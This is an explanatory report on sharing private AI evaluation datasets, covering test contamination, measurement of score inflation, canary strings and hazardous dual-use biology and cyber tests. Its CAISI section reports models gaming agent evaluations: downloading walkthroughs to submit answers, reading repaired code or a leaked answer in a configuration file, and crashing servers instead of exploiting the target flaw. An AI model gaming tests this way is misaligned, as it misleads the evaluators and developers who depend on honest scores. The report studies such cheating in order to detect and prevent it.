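# Sharing private AI evaluation datasets with developers, evaluators and national security bodies

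## What is a private evaluation dataset, and who might be given it?

An evaluation dataset is a collection of tasks or questions that testers put to an artificial intelligence model, together with the answer keys, rubrics or solutions for marking its responses. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code, much of it from the internet, and produce text, code or actions in reply to an instruction. Companies consider the scores when deciding whether to release a model, governments when judging its risks, and buyers when choosing between products.

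A private evaluation dataset is one that its holder, the organisation that controls it, does not publish. The holder decides who may see it and how much of it they may see. Such datasets are used mainly for capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. Many other evaluation datasets are public, and for years this worked well because researchers could work towards the same goal and check each other's claims. But models sometimes reached that goal quickly. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) reports that models had exhausted GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, within a year of its launch.

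### One test item, from writing to score

In an invented example about a village library, an item's author writes a **question**: using a file of 600 loan records, count the books overdue on 14 March, then tell the librarian in at most three sentences which section has the worst problem. The author works out the correct count, 37, and records it as the **answer key**. The explanation has no single correct wording, so the author also writes a **rubric**, which sets out what a response must contain to earn each point. This one gives two points for naming the children's section and stating its count, one point for naming the section alone, and nothing otherwise.

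The model works on this item in a **task environment**, here an isolated computer (a sandbox) with the loan file, a programming tool and no internet connection. A harness, made up of prompts, tools and control logic, lets the model work through several steps instead of answering at once.

The evaluator runs the item and keeps a **transcript**, the full record of the instruction, the model's intermediate output, the programs it wrote, their results and the final answer. In this run, the first program returns 41 because it counts books due on 14 March. A second program excludes them, and the model gives 37 as its answer. A script compares that number with the key. Another language model applies the rubric to the explanation and awards two points.

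Turning transcripts into a **score** involves several choices. Suppose the evaluator runs the item five times and the model succeeds in four. The same transcripts give the item a score of 0.8 if the runs are averaged, or 1 if one success in five is enough. Now suppose the dataset has 100 items and the model solves 83. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, ISED, works through this case and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, the range of scores to expect on a fresh set of similar questions. A rival model that solves 87 may therefore be no better.

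Truong and colleagues divide all this into two parts. The *content* of a test is its questions, answer keys and scoring rules, including the rule that combines item results into one number. The *design* is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For the library item, the design might be a claim that the dataset measures skill at answering practical questions from untidy records, backed by human clerks' scores on the same items. A holder can publish the design in detail without revealing any of the questions.

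Some evaluation content is harder to keep private than the rest. The answer key can stay on the holder's machine. The question has to reach the model on every attempt, and if a company hosts that model, the question also reaches the company's servers. The rubric goes to whoever hosts the judge. The transcript contains the question and, whenever the model succeeds, the answer.

### Why a holder keeps a dataset private

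The most common worry is contamination, the presence of test material or close variants of it in a model's training data. A model that has trained on the library item can return 37 without counting anything, and its score then overstates what it can do with a file it hasn't seen. Researchers have measured, to some extent, how often this happens and how much it changes scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, notes that keeping the questions, the answers or both private lowers the risk. ISED recommends that holders never publish a portion of the dataset, called a held-out set, and compare scores on it with scores on the published portion. ISED adds that the held-out set has to be large, because developers can use released items to generate similar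 ones and train on those.

Some evaluation content is hazardous regardless of its effect on scores. A test of whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a network may need questions with detailed, correct answers that would be useful to someone with harmful intent. ISED would allow such data to be shared only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for it.

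A more ordinary reason to keep a dataset private is its commercial value. Good test items take expert labour, and a company that has paid for them may not want its rivals to have them free. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), on comparing a system's performance across groups of people, observed that development teams may resist publishing an evaluation if it would give competitors an advantage. Selling access creates other problems. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, a data company that runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to model developers. The test and training data may share patterns that benefit Scale's clients, and outsiders cannot inspect the tests to check.

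Classification is a legal status that a government gives to information, and it binds holders whether or not they agree with it. It doesn't always match how hazardous the information is. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say that tests in areas such as cybersecurity may contain sensitive material whose leak could have large national security consequences, and much of that material will be unclassified. A classified question might also teach an attacker no new methods but still reveal which attacks a government expects.

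One dataset can have several of these reasons at once. A cyber test that a contractor writes for a defence agency could easily have all four, and they call for different protection. A non-disclosure agreement goes a long way towards protecting a commercial asset. It does much less about a log file that ends up in a training run by accident, and it cannot make classified material lawful to read. The reasons also expire differently. Contamination stops mattering once the holder retires the test, whereas instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous. So a holder who says only that a dataset is "private" has left out most of what a would-be recipient needs to know. (The list of four is not complete, either. HELM, an otherwise very open set of tests from Stanford, withholds some medical items to protect patients.)

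### The holder and the recipients

The holder of a private evaluation dataset may not have written it or own it. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data inside an environment it controls, which is known as sequestered testing. The programme accepts datasets from outside providers as well as models, according to ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards. In those cases, the dataset's provider, its holder (NIST) and the model's developer are three separate parties.

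A recipient is any person or organisation to whom the holder gives some or all of a private dataset. The policy this subject turns on recognises three groups:

- Model developers, the companies that build the models, use test data to find weaknesses, to fix them, and to check results that outsiders report about their products.
- Third-party evaluators, public or private organisations that test models they did not build, run the data against those models and report what they find.
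- National security bodies, government agencies with defence, intelligence, nuclear, biosecurity or cyber security duties, use test data to judge whether a model would help an attacker or a hostile state.

These roles overlap in practice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is an evaluator by this definition, and it argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. Scale AI has described an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute under which the government helps create the tests, Scale runs them, and the developer chooses whether the government sees the results. A government can therefore help write a test without learning how a given model did on it.

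ISED also sorts audiences into three groups, but its groups are the public, trusted actors (governments, evaluation networks and oversight bodies) and developers. Under its scheme, the public should get enough to understand a result without getting the means to misuse it. A policy that covers only developers, evaluators and national security bodies leaves open what the public should be given.

### Sharing data, results, method and model access

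Debates about "sharing evaluations" often run together four things that a holder or developer can grant separately.

Sharing the *dataset* means handing over its contents, including the library question, the answer key, the rubric and the loan file. Anyone who has these can rerun the test, check it for errors, or train a model on it.

Sharing results can mean sharing only a score, which reveals almost nothing about the questions, or sharing transcripts, which partly shares the dataset itself. As an example of how transcripts can be useful, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST (formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 renamed CAISSI), cites the public logs for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. After testers discovered that models could find solutions in the history of the code they were working on, outsiders used those logs to check how much the loophole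 had affected the leaderboard. For private tests, CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest as a held-out set.

Sharing the *method* means explaining how the holder built and validated the dataset and how the evaluator ran it. When the content is too sensitive to release, ISED recommends sharing the method instead, with descriptive data and perhaps some synthetic examples. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state, among other things, which model and harness they tested, how much time and computing they allowed, and how they checked for contamination. *EA-Graph* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, publishes the design of its test generator, its procedures and its analysis code, but releases the generated test worlds and correct answers only on justified request. Each released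 copy carries its own canary string, a unique marker that would show whose copy had leaked if it later turned up in public or in a model's training data. Publishing the method still carries some risk. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer who knows exactly which metric an evaluator will use can raise that metric without improving the underlying ability.

*Model access* runs in the opposite direction, from the developer to the evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to train the model further. It treats information about the model and time to test it as separate from these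 kinds of access. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with an excellent private dataset but poor access may still miss a dangerous capability, whatever the rules on who sees the questions.

Evaluators who ask a developer only for access to its model may end up giving the developer their test as well. They usually reach the model through an interface that the company operates, so in principle the company can record every question. Bucknall and colleagues note that the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, responded to this problem by keeping two hidden sets. They used a "semi-private" set to test OpenAI's o3 model, accepting some risk of leakage (test material reaching people not meant to have it), and did not expose the fully private set to the company's servers.

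### The policy and the two aims behind it

Under the policy examined here, holders of private evaluation datasets should share them only with developers, third-party evaluators and national security bodies. Each recipient should see only the parts of the data that could change a decision it has to make.

The policy restricts content by default and requires the recipient to give a reason for access. This departs from the usual default in science and, officially, in AI testing. ISED's default is maximum transparency, with exceptions for listed dangers.

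Sharing an evaluation dataset helps make results reproducible, because others can repeat the test, check whether they get the same answer and find any mistakes. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, published its evaluation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, along with the dataset and code. Many researchers have since used that material to question ProPublica's conclusions, which they could not have done with only a score and a paragraph describing the method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Supporters of full openness add that hidden tests give an advantage to whoever has privileged access, and that the way to deal with contamination is to keep writing new questions.

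The other aim is to keep tests uncontaminated, which conflicts with the first. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) proposes that evaluators treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network, and concedes that this badly weakens reproducibility. Under that rule, the library item counts as leaked the first time an evaluator sends it to a hosted model, so a policy of limited sharing cannot work. The rule seems too strict as an account of how exposure affects a test. ARC-AGI's two hidden sets make more sense if exposure comes in degrees, and a question that has passed through one company's servers is less useful than a fresh one but still has some value. The rule is more convincing as a warning that a holder can verify very little once the data have left.

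Limited sharing is meant to preserve some secrecy and some reproducibility. A second evaluator with the same data can rerun the test, but the public has to trust the organisations with access, including the company whose model is being tested.

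## How do test questions get into training, and how much do they distort scores?

Limited sharing can prevent leaks through public downloads or careless recipients, but test questions also reach training data in other ways. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer uses smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as coding tasks that are checked automatically, to turn the model into a useful assistant or agent. A test question can enter at either stage, and can enter post-training without ever having been on the web.

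### The routes, and what limited sharing does about each

The best-known route is through web crawls, which copy public datasets from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face into pre-training data. Keeping a dataset off the web keeps its questions out of these crawls, but the material behind them may still be included. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that test writers often start from public text. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, has a hidden portion, but its passages come from Wikipedia.

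People also post solutions. Contestants publish walkthroughs after hacking competitions, and medical exam questions turn up on revision sites with the answers. SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem because its tasks are real bugs in open-source software, and the maintainers published the fixes years ago. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training as one reason for dropping the test, alongside faulty test items. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could write out some of the original fixes from memory. Restricting access to the test couldn't have prevented this, because the answers were on the web before the test existed. Restriction helps only when the tasks are new and nobody who solves them can post the solutions.

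Running a test can leak it too, because the company that hosts the model can store the questions and later train on them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose candidates forget most of what they read. In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had to send all of GSM1k, a new set of arithmetic problems, through other companies' interfaces to test their models. They wrote in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that they believed providers do not typically train on such data, but they kept a few finished problems out of the dataset in case that belief was wrong. Limiting who receives a dataset does not prevent this kind of leak, since the developer gets the questions during testing even if the holder has not chosen it as a recipient. To prevent it, the holder needs either to run the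 model on its own machines or to get a binding promise that the developer will not keep the prompts.

Contractors handle test items before any model does, and their files can end up in a training set by mistake or through a sale. GSM1k shows how many people may be involved. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems and trusted colleagues reviewed them. Other annotators then solved the problems without seeing the answers, which eliminated about a third, and a quality team audited the rest. Nineteen more people tried to tell the new problems from old ones, and fourteen solved some of them under a time limit. This doesn't mean that anyone leaked a problem, but such leaks leave little public trace, so their frequency is hard to estimate. Limited sharing reduces this risk if the holder's conditions bind a recipient's contractors as well as the recipient.

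A developer can also train on questions that nobody copied. It takes some known items, has people or a model write hundreds more in the same style, and trains on those. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for this kind of targeting and keeps "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data. Limited sharing closes this route to a developer that never sees an item. For a developer that is a recipient it does the reverse, and even a published sample gives outsiders something to imitate. (A developer can also overfit without seeing any questions, by submitting version after version to a hidden test and keeping the best scorer.)

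### Answers that the model finds during the test

A model with internet access may be able to look up the answer to a test question it never trained on. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web over many steps, on six sets of medical questions. They recorded whether the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer in each run. By their count, this happened on about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older dataset that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, and about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA.

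On MedMCQA, the agent got 97.5% of questions right when it had found the answer and 84.4% when its searches had only turned up web addresses associated with a test. Wang and colleagues note that this comparison assumes the two groups of questions are equally hard. They estimate that overall scores were inflated by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The commercial product Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another of the sets.

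At CAISI, Hamin and Edelman searched the agency's records of past agent tests for the same behaviour, which they call solution contamination. Unlike training contamination, it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how, because there were too many transcripts to read by hand, three language models read each one alongside a rubric and the intended solution, and rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. The team reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful case.

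In 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, a model succeeded by using an answer from the web. CAISI found three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for its predecessor o3. In one of them, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of the secret string that proves success, and submitted what it found. The rate on SWE-bench Verified was 0.1%, including two cases in which o3 fetched a newer version of the software it had to repair and read how someone else had repaired it. CAISI also discovered that a task's configuration file accidentally contained a Cybench answer, and that agents had found it.

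Rates that low would barely change a score. But they are lower bounds, and averages over many models, most of which never succeeded in this way. The models that did were among the most capable agents in the sample. CAISI published these figures in late 2025, and stronger agents will probably find more.

Limited sharing would have prevented little of this cheating, because the walkthroughs and the repaired code were public anyway. Restricting models' internet access during tests does more to prevent it. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will run coding tests fully offline and let models in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. These restrictions make the tests less realistic, since some tasks need the web and a real attacker would have it. CAISI also suggests that test developers share written solutions only on request,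 which would apply limited sharing to the answers alone.

Keeping test questions private also doesn't fix a weak scoring rule. The highest rate in CAISI's summary, 4.8%, came from an internal version of CVE-Bench that includes private tasks. The models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but some crashed the server instead.

### What a leak is worth in points

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 40% of them without having seen them before. Thirty of the questions have leaked, and the model always gets those right. It solves 40% of the other 170, which is 68, so its total is 98 out of 200, or 49%. It would have solved 12 of the leaked questions anyway, so the leak adds 18 correct answers, or 9 percentage points.

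If a fraction *f* of the questions has leaked and the model's true score is *p*, the leak adds *f* × (1 − *p*) to the score. With 15% of the questions leaked, a model with a true score of 40% gains 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9 points, while one with a true score of 90% gains only 1.5 points. Leaks raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong models, and can make a weak model look nearly as good as a strong one. So a small gap between a strong model's scores on old and new questions is poor evidence that its training data were clean.

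### Early comparisons with fresh questions

The simplest way to measure the effect is to write new questions like the old ones and compare scores. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it reported strong results on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. A social media user then showed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, the chance of all ten successes being on the old problems would be about 1 in 185,000. Twenty problems are too few to estimate how much of GPT-4's overall score came from memorization, but they were enough to discredit the claim of no contamination.

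GSM1k was a much more careful version of the same idea. It was modeled on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, and matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved on average 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. A model with no contamination should have scored about the same on both.

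Several families of models did worse on the new problems, with accuracy falling by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) gives 13% for this result, which doesn't match the figure in the study.) Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2 dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

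The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues considered whether the models' developers had cleaned the training data better or the models could solve the questions without having seen them. They leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also supports this explanation, since a model that truly solves 95% of a test can gain at most 5 points, even if every question has leaked.

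Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, tried to match old and new questions more formally. They wrote a "retro-holdout", a held-out set for a test that never had one. It covered the non-adversarial questions about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The new questions had to pass four checks. Models that predated TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets, a classifier had to be unable to tell the sets apart, human judges had to be unable to do so either, and the spread of meanings had to be similar.

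They then tested twenty models and found inflation of up to 16 points, including 13.1 for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4. This is the largest effect among the early studies, but the check that the two sets were equally difficult was loose. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference between the sets was 7 to 8 points. A difference in difficulty could therefore explain much of the smaller gaps, such as the 8.5 points for Mistral 7B, but probably not a gap of 16.

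### Measurements since 2025

All of those models are now obsolete, and developers have had years to clean up their data, but some evidently haven't. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training, on 20 public tests. Each model was shown a few solved examples and a question, then allowed to keep writing after it had answered. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which appeared in its prompt. After answering one programming problem from a set called HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including a spelling mistake from the original. The order suggests that the training data contained the dataset file or a copy of it, rather than scattered discussions of single problems.

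The study then marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the scores:

| Base model | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked items marked wrong | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 73.8% | 4.4% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 96.3% | 80.1% |

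The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. But the adjusted score is a penalty and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what the model can do, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.2 to 17.2. These scores imply that it solved about 92% of the problems it recited and about 86% of the rest. If the unrecited problems show its true ability, the leak added about 5 points to its score, far less than the 74 points the adjustment removes. The leak may have added more than 5 points, because the strict matching rule misses problems that the model has only half memorised. Still, the study is much better evidence that the tests leaked than of how much the leaks raised scores.

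The evidence on post-training comes from changing familiar tasks and checking whether models adapt. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks, and success fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

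A different experiment used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks whose scoring tests the agent does not see while it works. In one task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it included vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but its instructions never mentioned. An automatic judge found similar statements on 9 of 63 tasks during ordinary work, against 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi-K3. A good musician could guess sensible vocal ranges, so a single case proves little. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker gives stronger evidence. When they edited a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule, the model kept following the hidden rule. None of this shows how the models learned the rules. They might have come from a public copy of the tests, a data supplier or logs of earlier runs.

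Other recent studies hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in, which should be hard if the model has never seen the item. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed the missing parts substantially more often on existing tests than on newly generated ones. They also guessed some correctly on the new tests, probably because multiple-choice options often follow a pattern. Guessing rates on existing tests therefore need to be compared with rates on new questions.

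*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) used matching wording to judge that 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were contaminated, and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points. The breakdown by subject deserves less weight because the 513 questions cover 57 subjects, an average of nine each. At that average, the 66.7% contamination rate for philosophy would represent only six questions.

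Contamination doesn't always distort scores enough to matter. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several mental skills, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as much better on the public part. The typical difference between the two estimates was smaller than the margin of error for a single model. This is good evidence against a leak that favoured particular models, but weaker evidence against one that helped every model equally, because the same results can occur if the public questions are simply easier.

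Across these studies, the distortion ranges from nothing measurable to 16 points, with several estimates between 3 and 8. It varies so much by model and by test that a dataset holder cannot correct scores by subtracting a standard amount.

### Why a held-out set of 200 questions can miss the leak

GIM's private part is a held-out set of the kind ISED recommends, so the holder does not have to write a matching set afterwards. If the holder splits the dataset at random before publishing any of it, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance.

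Now take the model from the worked example, which scores 49% on 200 public questions and 40% on 200 held-out ones. The gap is 9 points, which is exactly what the leak added. But each score comes from a limited sample of questions and could easily have been a few points higher or lower. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.049

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, or about 10 points. The evaluator can therefore say only that the true gap lies somewhere between about −1 and 19 points. Zero is inside the interval, so the result is compatible with no leak at all. If the holder repeated this exercise many times with fresh questions, it would detect the leak a little less than half the time.

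Most of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in each set, so running the same questions five times would not help much. Adding questions does help, and the holder would need about 475 in each part to catch this leak four times out of five. With 1,205 in each, the size of GSM1k, the margin of error shrinks to about 4 points. Enlarging only the held-out part cannot bring the margin below about 7 points, because the 200 public questions alone contribute that much. A holder that owns just 200 questions and splits them in half has a margin of about 14 points.

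A small private dataset can give a reasonable estimate of a model's ability and still be nearly useless for detecting leaks. Tests that check whether a model can recite questions avoid this problem, because one verbatim copy of an unpublished question is strong evidence of a leak. These tests miss cases where the model learned from a question but can't repeat it. The comparison with held-out questions works only while they stay unseen, and each run through a developer's interface makes that a little less certain.

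### Canary strings

Canary strings are unique markers that authors put in their datasets. Developers can search their training data for a marker and remove any document that contains it, and outsiders can prompt a finished model to see whether it produces the marker. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea.

Filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it and the marker stays with the questions, which it often doesn't. If someone copies the library question into a forum post without the file header, filters that look for the marker will miss the post. Translations, synthetic variants and the public source of a question won't carry the marker either. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues add that dataset authors use canaries inconsistently and that anyone can remove them. The test can also give false positives, because a model may have learned a canary string from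 an article about canaries.

When a dataset has only a few recipients, it is still worth putting a different canary in each copy, as EA-Graph does. This takes little effort, though it offers little protection against someone who intends to cheat.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* goes further and argues that authors should release test sets in a form that evaluators can use but models cannot learn from. If that worked reliably, contamination would no longer be a reason to keep a dataset private, although the other reasons would remain.

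### Reporting train-test overlap

Developers know what they trained on, so they could report how much of each test was in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues call this train-test overlap. The usual way to measure it is to split each test question into overlapping sequences of several words or characters, called n-grams, and count the questions that share an n-gram with the training data.

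A survey checked the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers gave enough information for outsiders to judge the overlap between training data and test questions. Four of them had released their training data, and five had published a method and figures. The other 21 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2, had reported scores on public tests without adequate overlap figures. The survey gave credit for a clear description and a number, without judging whether the method was sound.

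GPT-4 was one of the nine. OpenAI had published an overlap analysis for it, yet the model solved all the old Codeforces problems and none of the new ones. So a developer can publish a fairly detailed overlap report and still miss a serious leak.

The limits of matching runs of words explain part of this. The method misses paraphrases, translations and summaries, and it counts harmless overlaps, such as a stock phrase from law-school admission questions or a news quotation that appears in both the test and the training data. Developers choose different run lengths and thresholds, so their figures are hard to compare. They may also disagree about which stages of training to include. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues tried to organise a common protocol and attracted interest from Writer, Meta and Cohere, but most developers had little incentive to join.

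Outsiders can test whether a model was trained on test questions without seeing its training data. For example, they can ask the model to complete a question from its opening words, or check whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in a shuffled one. A developer can defeat such tests by training the model not to reveal what it has memorised. These tests work best as a check on the developer's own figures for overlap.

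Calls for disclosure have grown more specific since the survey. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recommends routine decontamination reports and adjusted scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

These proposals suit public tests better than private ones. A developer cannot search its training data for questions it has never seen, so to report overlap with a private dataset, either the holder would have to give the developer the questions or the developer would have to give the holder access to its training data. The holder could instead send hashes, which are codes computed from short passages, for the developer to compare with hashes of its own data. That would catch verbatim copies but miss paraphrases.

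## When are the questions themselves dangerous to share?

A leaked test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, and writing new questions would not undo that. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described datasets for testing dangerous capabilities as dual use, meaning they can be used for protection or harm, because other people could fine-tune models on them. Fine-tuning gives a finished model extra training on a small, specialised dataset.

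They urged similar caution about test results, techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous. A result can be sensitive even without the questions. They repeated a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They wrote only one sentence about datasets, which doesn't estimate how much a model would gain from such training or consider a person who simply reads the test.

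### What an attacker could learn from a test

The answer key is the most obvious hazard, because it contains correct answers that experts have usually checked. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that at least two experts from different organisations checked every question in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice set on biology, chemistry and computer security. Someone searching the web for the same facts also finds errors, and may not know enough to recognise them. A rubric can reveal more than an answer key, since it may list everything a good response must contain.

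Tests of AI agents often use a program to mark the results, as does ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks from the research organisation SecureBio. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends automatic checks because they are objective and fast. Speed and objectivity would also help an attacker, who could submit repeated attempts until one passed, or use the program to train a model by trial and error.

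In a cyber test, the answer may be a working attack. Li and colleagues point out that it can take years to find a flaw in a high-value target and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Once someone has built the exploit into a tool, people with much less skill can use it. But an exploit is of little use once everyone has patched the flaw, so this hazard tends to fade faster than the biological kind.

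A collection of questions can be dangerous to share even if each question is harmless on its own. For example, a test might contain 300 multiple-choice questions on repairing antique clocks, written by people with decades of experience. Each answer is in some manual, but the manuals run to thousands of pages, and a beginner could learn from the test which 300 details matter. The wrong options are also informative, because good question writers choose mistakes that people really make.

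Test designers have reason to make their collections complete in this way. Liu and colleagues say that tasks are particularly informative when each one corresponds to a step on a pathway to harm, because the scores together indicate whether a model could manage the whole pathway. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it also produces an outline of the pathway. Li and colleagues evidently worried about this. They wrote that a public test cannot list every area of dual-use biology, and for one stage of their threat model they added almost nothing beyond historical cases. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test raises the same problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of testing its own model, biosecurity experts selected the test's pathogens for their potential use in weapons, so the list of pathogens provides expert advice even without the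 questions.

### How much would a model gain from training on one?

Li and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on Shevlane and colleagues' worry, although they designed them to test whether their unlearning method had really removed chosen knowledge from a finished model. In the first, they took half of the biology and cyber questions with their answers and trained a simple classifier to read the right option from the altered model's internal state. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. In the second, they fine-tuned an altered model on computer-security text from GitHub, and its score on the cyber questions recovered.

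So public text recovered knowledge that hundreds of test questions had not. The comparison is rough because the classifier could only read what was in the model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. Both experiments also used small, now-obsolete models, and recovering suppressed knowledge is probably easier than teaching something new. Still, a few hundred short questions look like poor training material compared with the literature they draw on. The risk would be greater with a large set that had worked solutions, or with one that covered things the literature lacks.

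### Where test builders drew the line

Builders of five biology and weapons-related tests have made different decisions about what to publish. WMDP, ABC-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test measure what models can do. The last of these is SecureBio's set of questions about things that go wrong in laboratory work with viruses. The tests in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) and *BioDisclose* (2026) mainly measure how models respond to risky requests, but their builders face the same decision.

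| Test | Size | Published | Withheld | Who has the withheld part | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 questions | All 4,157, with answers | 122 further biology questions | The builders | Sensitive information |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Description and scores | The full question set | Major AI companies | Dual-use laboratory methods |
| ABC-Bench | 3 tasks, each with up to 10 variations | Task designs, scoring criteria and most prompts | The prompt for the most sensitive task | Major AI companies have run the tasks | Risk of drawing attention to dangerous ideas |
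| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 107 evaluations | Two paired examples | The full set | Restricted access | Accepted practice in biosecurity research |
| *BioDisclose* | 24 core scenarios | Redacted prompts, rubric, code and overall results | Operational details | Restricted access | Avoiding the spread of unnecessary detail |

WMDP's release rests on the idea of a proxy. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into general science, which models should keep, information that would directly help an attacker, which they would not publish, and a band in between. They wrote their questions in the middle band, on topics that are precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous material. They then asked experts to flag anything sensitive and removed it. Because most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers assessed the publication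 against American export controls, which restrict the transfer of weapons-related technical information abroad. The work cost over $200,000. (The count above is from Li and colleagues; at least one later paper gives 3,668.)

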